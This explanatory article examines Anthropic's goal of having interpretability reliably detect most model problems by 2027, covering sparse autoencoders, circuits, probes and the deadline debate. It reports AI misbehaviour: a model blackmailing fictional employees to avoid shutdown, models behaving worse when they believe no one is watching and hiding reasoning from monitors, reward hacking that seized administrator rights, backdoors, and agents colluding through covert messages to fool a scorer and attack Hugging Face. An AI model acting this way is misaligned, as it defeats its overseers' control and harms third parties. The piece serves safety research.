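# Anthropic's goal that interpretability should reliably detect most AI model problems by 2027

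## What Anthropic said in April 2025, and the research behind it

On 24 April 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that the company had "a goal of getting to 'interpretability can reliably detect most model problems' by 2027". Anthropic develops the Claude family of large language models, which are neural networks that produce text one word or word fragment at a time. Interpretability research tries to explain what such a network does by examining the numbers it computes between the question and the answer. Anthropic's approach, mechanistic interpretability, aims to identify which computations inside the network cause which behaviour.

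Amodei stated the goal in one sentence of a long essay, in a passage urging more researchers to join the field. He put the wording in quotation marks, as though the phrase were already in use inside the company, but cited no document for it. He didn't define "model problems", "reliably" or "most", so it is unclear whether a method that catches six problems in ten would be enough. He also didn't specify which models the method has to work on or who would judge the result. "By 2027" is ambiguous too, since it can mean the start or the end of that year.

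### Three claims with different dates

Press reports soon merged the 2027 goal with two larger ambitions from the same essay. According to the headline of ITdaily's *Brain Scan for AI*, the chief executive aimed to understand AI models by 2027. Gülen's (2025) *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027* reported the goal accurately in its opening sentence, but its headline overstated it considerably.

Amodei called the "brain scan" Anthropic's "long-run aspiration". He described a checkup of a state-of-the-art model that would very probably find a wide range of issues, from a tendency to lie to weaknesses that users could exploit. Developers would use it the way a doctor scans a patient with an MRI machine, prescribes a drug, and scans again to see whether the drug is working. He gave no date for the full brain scan.

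The third claim is a personal bet. Amodei wrote that, if research stayed on its current course, he would "bet strongly" that interpretability would become "a true 'MRI for AI'" within 5 to 10 years of April 2025 (2030 to 2035), meaning a "reliable way to diagnose problems" even in very advanced systems. He also compared the brain scan to an MRI, so the two are probably the same thing. Gülen read them that way and gave five to ten years for the scans. But Amodei did not explicitly equate them, and near the start of the essay he used "MRI" for something stricter, an instrument that would "fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model".

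How the 2027 goal relates to the bet is less clear, because "reliably detect most model problems" and "reliable way to diagnose problems" are worded so similarly. The goal is presumably weaker, since detecting a fault takes less than diagnosing it, "most" allows for misses, and the goal doesn't specify that the method must work on the most advanced models. If it is not weaker, Anthropic was aiming to reach in under three years a point that its chief executive would bet on only for 2030 or later. That isn't a contradiction, since companies do set targets they expect to miss, but anyone who holds Anthropic to the 2027 date should apply it only to the goal, not to the brain scan. Anthropic's interpretability team page now describes the aim as using an understanding of models to "identify problems that are hard to see from the outside", and gives no year.

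### From neurons to features

Programmers write ordinary software line by line, so when it misbehaves, someone can find the faulty line. Developers of a language model write only the training procedure, which repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers in a network until the network gets good at predicting the next word in a huge body of text. Nobody chooses the strategies the network learns. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who did much to start mechanistic interpretability, likes to say that such systems are grown more than they are built.

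Developers can inspect every part of the resulting network. It consists of layers of simple units called neurons, and each neuron combines the numbers it receives into one number that it passes on. These numbers are the network's activations for a given input. Developers can read all of them but lack a way to know what they mean.

The obvious way to study a network is one neuron at a time, and this worked fairly well in networks that classify images. By Amodei's account, researchers between 2014 and 2020 found neurons that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels. They could even see that the car neuron responded to wheel neurons firing below the body of the car. After Olah, Amodei and their colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic, they studied language models and again found a few neurons with a clear meaning, but the vast majority responded to a mix of unrelated words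 and ideas.

Their explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. The activations of a layer with *n* neurons can be treated as a point in *n*-dimensional space, and each concept is assumed to correspond to a direction in that space, which interpretability researchers call a feature. Only *n* directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but a space with thousands of dimensions has room for vastly more that are *almost* perpendicular. The network can use these if it tolerates a little interference between concepts. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts, which is why reading neurons one by one gives a jumble.

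To recover them, Anthropic's team and others borrowed a technique from signal processing, the sparse autoencoder. This is a second, much simpler network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first out of a large stock of candidate features, using only a few at a time. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, at that time Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Write **x** for the activations at one point in the text. The autoencoder first computes a strength for each feature *i*,

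$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{e}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i),$$

where ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so that a feature is either off or on to some degree. It then rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of feature directions $\mathbf{d}_i$,

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i,$$

and training adjusts all these quantities to make the following as small as possible, on average over many texts:

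$$\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|.$$

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds a penalty for every active feature, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The autoencoder therefore learns to represent each point in the text with a few features from a large dictionary. The formula doesn't measure whether people can understand the features, but researchers found empirically that they can. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that the quantity they could optimise was only a proxy for what they cared about.

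The team trained three autoencoders, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on activations from the middle layer of the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active for any one word or word fragment, and the autoencoders' reconstructions accounted for at least 65 percent of the variation in the activations. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Japanese, Russian and Greek, and to photographs of it, although the team had trained the autoencoders only on text. Another responded to mistakes in code across several programming languages, but not when a misspelling from the code appeared in an English sentence.

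A feature could still match its label by coincidence, so the team changed the values of features and observed how the model responded. When they forced the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its highest natural value, the model began to describe itself as the bridge in answers to ordinary questions. Anthropic made a version of the model with this feature amplified, "Golden Gate Claude", which brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Forcing the code-error feature up made the model report an error in a correct program. Forcing it down on a faulty program made the model give the output the program would have produced without the fault. These experiments, known as steering, are the best evidence that features help cause the model's behaviour.

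Two findings from the same paper matter more for detecting model problems than the bridge example does. First, the team found features for deception, power-seeking, flattery and security holes in code, but warned readers not to make much of their existence, since a model trained on many stories about liars will have some representation of lying whether or not it lies. Second, the team had trouble measuring sensitivity, which is whether a feature fires every time its concept is present. They could check that the concept was present when the feature fired strongly. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model, scored about a thousand examples for each of four chosen features, and the strongest activations all matched the label well. Sensitivity, the property a detector needs, was much harder to test, and they left it to later work.

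### Circuits and probes

To see how a model gets from a question to an answer, researchers have to trace how its features affect each other. They call a group of connected features that carries out a step of this process a circuit. A month before Amodei's essay, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a more readable stand-in for the model, with 30 million features spread over all its layers, and used it to graph which features influenced which for one prompt at a time.

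Amodei gave the example of a sentence that ends "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The graph suggested something closer to reasoning in two steps than to recalling a memorised answer. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activated features that push the model towards naming a capital city. The Texas features and the name-a-capital features then jointly promoted "Austin". A more direct route from Dallas towards the answer operated alongside.

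Since the graph describes the stand-in, the team tested it against the real model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the name-a-capital features barely changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the name-a-capital features, the model produced words that were not capitals. Finally, they kept the question about Dallas but replaced the Texas features with the California features from a parallel question about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

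This result is impressive, but the example is a very short sentence about a well-known city. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases were the successes. The stand-in model behind the graphs copies the original imperfectly, and the differences appear as error terms that nobody can interpret. It also reuses the original's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words bear on the current one, without explaining it. Kahn wrote in Fortune (*Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*, 2025) that shifts of attention may be critical to how these models work. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort even for prompts of a few dozen words.

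Some of that work has since been automated. *ADAG* (2026) presents a pipeline that traces such graphs, sorts their parts into 64 clusters and describes each cluster without human involvement. Its test case was again questions about state capitals. Other researchers had by then found very similar two-step circuitry in Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, so the Dallas result is not specific to one company's model or tools, though it remains by far the best-studied example.

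Amodei's history of the field does not cover probes, an older and simpler alternative to features for detection. To build a probe, researchers collect texts that have some property and texts that lack it, such as true and false statements, record the model's activations on each, and fit a simple classifier that tells the two sets apart. They can then run the classifier on new activations with almost no computation. However, they need to know in advance what they are looking for and have examples of it.

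Templeton and colleagues argued that a feature dictionary has an advantage over probes because researchers train it once and then have millions of features, including some that nobody thought to look for. In a few case studies, they built probes from the same handful of examples that had led them to a feature. They could not make sense of the texts that activated the probes most, and in most cases steering with the probes failed where steering with the feature had worked. They added that the comparison used very few examples and that the advantage might not hold up in practice. A good probe may be enough to catch a problem researchers already know about, but the "most model problems" in the 2027 goal presumably include some that nobody has identified yet, and a method that needs labelled examples is little help in finding those.

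### How much of a model researchers had mapped

Amodei said that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and that it believed even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. Taken at face value, the first figure is about 3 percent of the second.

The true share was probably lower. The 30 million figure matches the size of the largest dictionary in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, but about 65 percent of its entries were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million words and word fragments. About 12 million were live, or 1.2 percent of a billion. All of them came from one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was not a small model.

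Neither number is reliable enough for a precise ratio. The count of features depends on the size of the dictionary. The single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest one split into eleven finer features in the largest, so the 12 million features don't each represent a separate concept. The billion is also uncertain. Templeton and colleagues wrote that they had no estimate of the total and would not know how to tell when they had found every feature. They thought it quite likely that they were short by orders of magnitude. Finding all the features in all the layers with their method would take more computing power than Anthropic had used to train the model, which they called untenable.

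A test with the boroughs of London gives a more concrete sense of the gap. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all of them when asked. The team found features for only about 60 percent, even in the largest dictionary. What was missing followed a pattern, in that the more often a concept appeared in the training text, the likelier it was to have a feature of its own. By their estimate, a concept that turns up once in a billion words would need a dictionary with about a billion live features. Ideas as common as lying or flattery are therefore within reach of a modest dictionary, while a problem that hangs on something rare and specific could be missing from it altogether. (It might still leave a trace, since a model can express a rare concept through several common ones, as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.)

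Research on circuits was further behind. Amodei wrote that researchers had found only a small number by hand, and that he expected a single model to contain millions. He and his colleagues were still hopeful. Josh Batson, one of the lead researchers on the circuits work, told Kahn that in another year or two people would know more about how these models think than about how people think.

These figures are old for this field. The feature count dates from May 2024 and the circuits from March 2025, and both describe models that Anthropic has since replaced several times. Anthropic now highlights natural language autoencoders, in which Claude learns to translate its own activations into readable text. Because this technique produces descriptions instead of a numbered list of features, it has no obvious equivalent of the 3 percent figure.

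Amodei imagined researchers knowing every concept and every circuit in a model, and asked, "So what?" He saw a remaining gap between theory and practical value. His evidence that Anthropic had begun to close it was a single recent exercise, in which several teams of investigators identified a fault that colleagues had deliberately planted in a model. Some of the teams used interpretability tools.

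## The argument for a deadline

Amodei attached a date to interpretability because he saw it as one side of a race. AI models were becoming more powerful quickly, researchers were learning to read them slowly, and he thought that understanding would do much less good if it arrived after the most powerful systems did. Amodei made this case in pieces, some of them in footnotes. Put in order, the steps are:

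1. Many of the risks of AI come from its opacity, in that nobody can say in detail why a model makes the choices it does.
2. Testing a model from the outside cannot settle whether it deceives people.
3. Systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027.
4. People can steer the progress of AI but cannot stop it.
5. Interpretability is on a path to work.

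He concluded that companies, researchers and governments should speed interpretability up so that it matures in time.

Amodei bet that a true "MRI for AI" would arrive between 2030 and 2035, but the systems he wanted to scan could arrive in 2026 or 2027, which leaves a gap of more than two years at best and about nine at worst. He hoped that export controls on chips would give democratic countries a lead of one or two years over China, and that they could use some of it for interpretability, but that lead would not quite close even the smallest gap. The 2027 goal is the only target in the essay that would arrive roughly on time if Anthropic met it. That is a likely reason for choosing 2027, though Amodei didn't explain the choice. He also wrote that the race was not "all-or-nothing", because each advance in interpretability improves the odds, so a detector that catches most problems in 2027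 would be worth having even if the full MRI came much later.

### Whether opacity causes the risks

Amodei wrote that many of the worries about generative AI "are ultimately consequences of this opacity". This isn't quite right for the risk that concerned him most. If a model has learned to deceive people, it got that tendency from its training and would have it whether or not anyone could see it. Opacity only hides the problem, but that is still serious because developers can't fix a problem they can't find. This is enough to support the rest of Amodei's sentence, that the risks "would be much easier to address if the models were interpretable".

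In other cases opacity is itself the problem. Where the law requires a lender to explain its mortgage decisions, the lender cannot use a model that nobody can explain, however good its decisions are. Amodei also blamed opacity for the polarised debate about AI risk. Researchers could not catch a model "red-handed" thinking deceitful thoughts, so people argued from theory, which some found compelling and others laughable. He said he could sympathise with both reactions.

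Interpretability can reveal faults in a model, so it only helps with dangers that come from faults. *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Amodei published in January 2026, gives a much fuller account of the dangers and sorts them into five groups: AI systems with harmful aims of their own, misuse for mass destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of very fast change. Interpretability bears mainly on the first group, and to some extent on misuse, since Amodei hoped it would expose the weaknesses that let users trick a model into giving dangerous help. It does very little about the other dangers. For example, if a dictator's models already do exactly what he tells them, understanding them perfectly would not make him less dangerous.

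The same essay describes a fault that Anthropic fixed, by Amodei's account, without needing to read the model's activations. Researchers told Claude not to cheat in training exercises where cheating was possible. It cheated anyway, apparently concluded that it must be a bad person, and then behaved badly in other ways. The solution was to invite Claude to cheat instead, so that cheating no longer implied anything about its character. However, Amodei's case for interpretability rests on faults that, unlike this one, don't show in the model's behaviour.

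He also called the lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* (2026) gives the steam engine as a counterexample, since people used it long before thermodynamics explained it. Unlike a steam engine, though, a model might behave differently when it is being inspected.

### What outside testing can settle

Amodei wrote that finding out whether a model is deceitful by talking to it is a bit like finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. He granted that the answers may not be useless, but called the method "very obviously unreliable".

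The comparison makes outside testing look worse than it is. Besides questioning a suspect, investigators usually check his story and watch what he does when he thinks he is alone. Developers can similarly test models in realistic scenarios and monitor them in use. Such tests had already exposed a good deal by the time of the January essay. In one experiment, testers told Claude that they were going to shut it down, and saw from its behavior alone that it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch.

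Outside tests cannot show that a model's clean record is genuine, and the evidence from 2026 supports Amodei on this point. He reported in January that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of Anthropic's pre-release tests as tests. When the company's interpretability team altered the internals of a test model so that it believed nobody was evaluating it, the model behaved worse. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes a similar problem with Astra, a powerful OpenAI model. Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test. When testers told it that someone was reading its chain of thought, the written log of its reasoning, it wrote much less there. According to Rodriguez, the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

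So outside testing can reveal deception but cannot rule it out. Amodei recognised that interpretability could fail in the same way. If developers train a model until its internals look honest, they may only teach it to look honest to the interpretability tools. He therefore wanted them to treat interpretability like an exam, being very hesitant to train directly on its results and not consulting it too often during a single training run, since each check lets a little information about the exam influence training.

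### How the 2026 or 2027 date has held

Amodei defined a "country of geniuses" as millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

Amodei's estimate of when this might exist has slipped a little. In April 2025 it was "as soon as 2026 or 2027". In January 2026 he said it could be as little as one to two years away, meaning 2027 or early 2028, but could also be considerably further out. In February he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), that progress had gone about as he expected, give or take a year or two. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026), summarised Amodei's position as 90 percent within ten years and possibly within 2026. Mowshowitz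 also noted that Amodei and Patel had said essentially nothing about alignment, the work of making a model's aims match its developers' intentions.

The models did improve a great deal during 2026. In a June essay Amodei wrote that the evidence of AI's power had become "undeniable", citing Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose skill at hacking had alarmed governments and banks. By September he thought progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. But he was still writing about the time left "before models reach critical levels of capability", which suggests he didn't think the country of geniuses had arrived.

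By December 2026, the first of his two years is nearly over without such a system, though 2027 remains possible. It would be unfair to call the forecast wrong, since "could" and "as soon as" commit him only to an earliest date. For the same reason, the forecast only weakly supports any particular deadline. A system that arrived in 2030 would fit it equally well and would give researchers three more years.

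The argument for a deadline still holds if powerful AI arrives late, provided weaker systems are dangerous enough, and the danger from weaker systems became Amodei's main worry. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that act on their own to complete a task, attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months of his September essay, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That would be between about March and September 2027, and it wouldn't require AI as capable as a Nobel Prize winner.

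### Whether interpretability is on a path to work

In 2025 Amodei based his optimism on the rate of progress. He wrote that a year earlier researchers could not trace a model's thoughts or identify millions of concepts inside it, and now they could do both. This shows that the field was advancing, but one good year is weak evidence about when it will reach its goal, particularly when nobody knows how many concepts are left to find.

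His later remarks are mixed. In January 2026 he said that Anthropic could identify "tens of millions" of features, which is no more than the 30 million he had cited nine months before. He did report practical progress, as Anthropic had begun to use interpretability in audits of new models before release. But in September, according to the Spanish-language news site Infobae, he wrote that people still understood only a tiny fraction of what goes on inside the models, much as he had said in 2025. Because the models have since become much larger, keeping that fraction steady would itself have taken a lot of work, but it hardly suggests that the field is about to catch up.

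Others in the field disagree about how far interpretability can go. Olah has said that a large part of what happens in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". *The Beauty of Something Grown*, which appeared in October 2026, describes mechanistic interpretability as very far from solved but reports a possible breakthrough. Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire AI, said that networks might be much easier to understand than assumed, possibly in the near term. Hyperdimensional cautioned that he may be wrong, or right about the finding and wrong about what it means. Until other researchers have checked the claim, it is little more than a reason to keep an open mind about the pace of progress.

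None of this refutes the 2027 goal, because detecting a model's problems may not require identifying all of its concepts, just as a doctor can find a fracture without knowing how bones grow. Experiments are needed to test whether model problems can be detected this way, because the share of concepts that researchers have identified isn't enough to tell.

### From steering to slowing down

Amodei revised the step about stopping progress more than the other four. In April 2025 he compared AI to a bus that people can steer but not stop. He wrote in a footnote that he doubted any slowdown to address risk was possible, even among companies in democratic countries, because market forces were too strong. But he thought a slowdown would be "just barely possible" if truly compelling evidence emerged that autonomous AI was dangerous, and that interpretability was the most likely source of such evidence.

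Amodei still wasn't asking for a slowdown in January 2026. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* lists interpretability as one of four defences against AI systems with harmful aims, alongside better training, coordination backed by legislation, and monitoring of models in use with public disclosure of problems. He compared interpretability to opening a watch that ticks normally and finding the part that will fail next month. Interpretability is less prominent in this essay than it was in 2025, when he gave it an essay of its own. Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), objected that Amodei had in effect recommitted to racing on the grounds that others would go ahead regardless.

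The change came in September, when Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that safety work has time to keep up. He had been convinced by AI's growing part in building its successors and by the attack on Hugging Face. By his account, both became apparent from what AI systems did, not from scans of their internals. He had expected interpretability to supply the compelling evidence, but it came from behaviour, and only after the damage. An optimist about interpretability could reply that this is why a detector that works before the damage is worth having.

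Amodei defended his earlier opposition to a pause. When others proposed one in 2023, he wrote, the question was what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently or deceive significantly, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn a lot from current models about what can go wrong, and that even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk.

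Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, listed the four areas that Amodei expected to benefit from the extra time: operational excellence (which includes monitoring and isolating models properly), alignment, interpretability, and testing. In her summary, interpretability would be usable almost like an fMRI scan of an AI's brain. This comparison may suit the research slightly better than the 2025 essay's MRI, because an fMRI scan records a brain's activity, whereas an ordinary MRI shows its structure. Both comparisons convey roughly the same hope, which remains unfulfilled.

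In November, Amodei (2026) argued for a position between racing and stopping in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called a pause "infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that people can build AI safely. But he wanted the industry to "slow down enough" to get through the most dangerous period. He wrote that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they "can look inside it to see what it is actually doing".

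Amodei promised that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that he could find no explanation of why Amodei believed AI could be built safely, or why he thought he would notice if he were wrong. A company can keep such a promise only if it has some way to detect danger. If models can pass outside tests by recognising that they are being tested, a good part of that detection has to come from interpretability.

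At the end of 2026 it was still unclear whether a slowdown could happen, though the idea had more support than Amodei expected in 2025. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, reported that about 1,337 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to help develop tools for pacing automated AI development. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support for Amodei's September essay, although Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* (2026) points out that Elon Musk of xAI endorsed no specific policy. Rodriguez noted that OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks to tighten its security.

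The obstacles to a slowdown are larger, however. Rodriguez argued that a company that holds back for a week loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals, so none wants to go first. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (2026), Donald Trump rejected the slowdown and the Chinese reaction was hostile. A slowdown would also be hard to verify. An opinion piece in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (2026), compares limits on AI's self-improvement with the treaties that capped nuclear missiles. Satellites could count missiles, but from outside, a data centre that is training its own successor looks like one that is answering users' questions. Single companies can evidently pause for short periods, but interpretability would benefit from a slowdown of one or two years across the industry, and nobody had arranged one by December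 2026.

Such a slowdown would weaken the case for 2027 in particular. The 2025 argument was that interpretability had to advance quickly because AI development would not slow down. If development did slow, even a little, the sensible date for a working detector would depend on how long the slowdown lasted, and the extra time would also have to cover three other kinds of work.

### Whether Amodei kept the 2027 goal

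Amodei doesn't appear to have restated, moved or withdrawn the goal in his discussions of interpretability during 2026. His January essay includes a dated goal for training. He thought it feasible in 2026 to train Claude so that it almost never goes against the spirit of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the values it wants Claude to have. His account of interpretability in the same essay has no date, and neither does Ball's summary of the four areas in the September essay. The "extra year or two" in the September essay refers to the arrival of critical capabilities, not to an extension of the goal. In November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, none of which has interpretability as its heading.

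The later essays may omit the 2027 goal because they are about risk in general and the pace of development, while the 2025 essay was about interpretability. The omission does not necessarily mean a quiet retreat. Still, the goal would have been an obvious thing to mention in September 2026, when Amodei was explaining what researchers could do with more time. On the evidence so far, the goal has not been reworded since April 2025.

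### The two readings of "by 2027"

On the stricter reading, "by 2027" means before the year begins, so the deadline is 1 January 2027, a little over 20 months after the essay. AiNews.com used this reading in *Anthropic CEO*, whose headline includes "Before 2027". On the looser reading, it means before the year ends, which gives Anthropic until 31 December 2027, about 32 months after the essay.

As of December 2026, the stricter reading puts the deadline at most a few weeks away, so the methods and results Anthropic has already published are nearly all there is to judge. Under the looser reading, about three-fifths of the time has passed, and poor results now would show that the company is behind, but not that it has failed.

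Companies that name a year as a target often mean any time within it, so it is reasonable to read "by 2027" as allowing until the end of that year. The race between interpretability and AI capabilities favours the stricter reading, that the goal should be met by the start of 2027. Amodei thought that very powerful systems could exist in 2026 or 2027, and a detector that became reliable in December 2027 might well arrive after them. He later feared that a swarm could seize the internet between March and September 2027, and such a detector would miss that whole period too. Since he gave no month, the fairest approach is to judge the goal provisionally at the start of 2027 and make a final judgement at the end.

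The later date gives researchers another year, but the goal also applies to newer models, which Amodei says have been improving much faster since the summer of 2026.

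## What counts as a "model problem"

Amodei's 2025 essay doesn't define a model problem. It comes closest in its description of the brain scan, which he wanted to find tendencies to lie or deceive, power-seeking, "flaws in jailbreaks", the model's cognitive strengths and weaknesses, "and much more". A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse, so he presumably meant the flaws that jailbreaks exploit. The essay has no other list of problems, but this one describes the brain scan, a longer-run aspiration than the 2027 goal, so applying it to the goal is an inference.

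He briefly mentioned other problems. Models may know things that would help someone build a biological or cyber weapon. They occasionally make mistakes that nobody can explain, and mortgage lenders need an explanation even for correct decisions. He also mentioned a "more exotic" problem, that models' opacity makes it hard to judge whether they are sentient. He thought asking a model would not settle the question, because training might have accidentally taught it to pretend to be fine.

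The mortgage example differs from the others because the model may have no fault, and a detector that finds no faults doesn't provide the explanation. Sentience isn't a fault either. The remaining problems fall into four kinds (tendencies, vulnerabilities, stored knowledge and gaps in ability), and a detector would need different evidence for each.

### What a detector would have to find

A tendency is something the model is inclined to do, such as lying, seeking power or flattering users. Templeton and colleagues warned that finding a feature for deception is not enough. A detector would have to show that the model uses this feature when it composes its own answers, and that the answers would change without it. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* mentions an example from Anthropic's research, in which Claude sometimes faked its logic to agree with a user. The written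 argument is misleading in such cases, which is a good reason to look at the model's internals.

Most tendencies show only on some inputs. A detector won't find a tendency to lie in a conversation that doesn't prompt the model to lie, so whoever runs the scan has to guess which situations would.

Vulnerabilities are harder to identify because they show only when someone attacks the model. Amodei wrote that the only way to discover a jailbreak is by trying, and he hoped that looking inside models might let developers block all jailbreaks systematically. To make that possible, a detector would have to establish how the model decides to refuse a request and which inputs get around that decision. The claim that a model has no jailbreaks covers every possible prompt. A probe that can tell when the model is processing a dangerous request, however the user has worded it, might still be useful for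 catching attacks in progress, though it wouldn't detect the underlying flaw.

A model's stored knowledge is in its weights, the fixed numbers that training produces, and most of it doesn't appear in the activations until a question requires it. Since features and probes work on activations, testers would have to ask about each dangerous subject and examine the model's internal response. They would need a list of these subjects, which is probably easier to write than a list of situations that might lead a model to lie. But a feature dictionary is most likely to miss rare and specialised concepts, which make up much of dangerous knowledge.

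How much this knowledge matters depends on how the company releases the model. Amodei noted that when a company publishes the weights, anyone can remove the guardrails. A company that runs the model on its own servers can also filter the outputs. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher at Princeton, said in VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* that many of the most effective safety techniques don't require opening up the model.

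Interpretability probably helps least with detecting gaps in a model's abilities. It would have to find something missing, such as a step the model never computes, whereas developers can count the model's mistakes on questions with known answers. Interpretability might help explain why a usually accurate model fails on a particular question. Amodei thought such failures kept AI out of safety-critical work, because nobody can set limits on the errors and even a few could do great harm.

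### False beliefs, learned cheating and hidden triggers

Suppose a model gives the wrong date for a treaty because most of the texts it learned from had the date wrong. The model is not lying, so a lie detector would rightly find nothing. To catch the error, testers need an independent source for the date, and once they have one they don't need to look inside the model. The developers will still want to correct the model, even though the fault comes from its training data.

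A model that makes up an answer to a question it knows nothing about is a different case, since its activations may carry some sign of uncertainty that a probe could pick up. People tend to call both cases hallucination. The Greek news site Liberal.gr, citing a TechCrunch report, said that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models hallucinated more than its other models and that the company did not know why. Ordinary tests were evidently enough to find the increase, but interpretability could have helped explain it.

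Reward hacking is when a model earns reward in training in a way its developers did not intend. OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 attack describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, though it could test inputs against a hidden copy. The agent found a weakness in the set-up that gave it access to that copy and pasted the code into its submission. It received a high reward, which made similar behaviour more likely later. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular timestamp, but the interface had no way to set one. It discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine, and changed the time, which also earned a reward.

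In both examples the fault began in the environment, which contained a loophole or an impossible request. Rewarding the behaviour then made it a tendency of the model, which can carry over to environments without the defect. Amodei's essay clearly counts this as a model problem, because its example of a fault that a team might plant for others to find is a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task.

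A detector could not determine whether the developers would object to a model's behavior. OpenAI pointed out that people often want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts, which makes it difficult to draw the boundary between wanted and unwanted shortcuts in training. A scan might show that a model is looking for a way around the task, but whether this is cheating depends on what the instructions allowed.

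Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is not obviously a fault either, since it is a skill that an artificial-looking test can prompt. It is a problem when a model behaves well only because it has noticed the test. A detector would therefore have to find both that the model represents the situation as a test and that its good behaviour depends on this. Anthropic looked for this dependence by making a test model believe that nobody was evaluating it.

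A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a code word. The fault is in the model, whatever its environment and instructions. But on every other input the model behaves normally, and it may compute normally too. A detector that reads activations would miss the backdoor unless testers happened on the trigger or the backdoor slightly changed the activations even while dormant. Stored knowledge is also hidden until an input draws on it, but testers can guess which subjects to ask about, while they have little chance of guessing an arbitrary code word.

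### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other AI developers, is the hardest case because the behaviour arose among many agents at once. Most of the public evidence comes from two investigations published on 26 August 2026. OpenAI summarised its own investigation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI and reported on them in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

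OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through a specified weakness and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some of them, usually those given impossible tasks, found that they could leave messages for one another in the folder names of an internal server. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

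Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would search their transcripts for cheating. So they tried to fool the scorer, and some 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack could not have gained them anything, because the scorer OpenAI was actually using did not check how an agent had obtained its flag.

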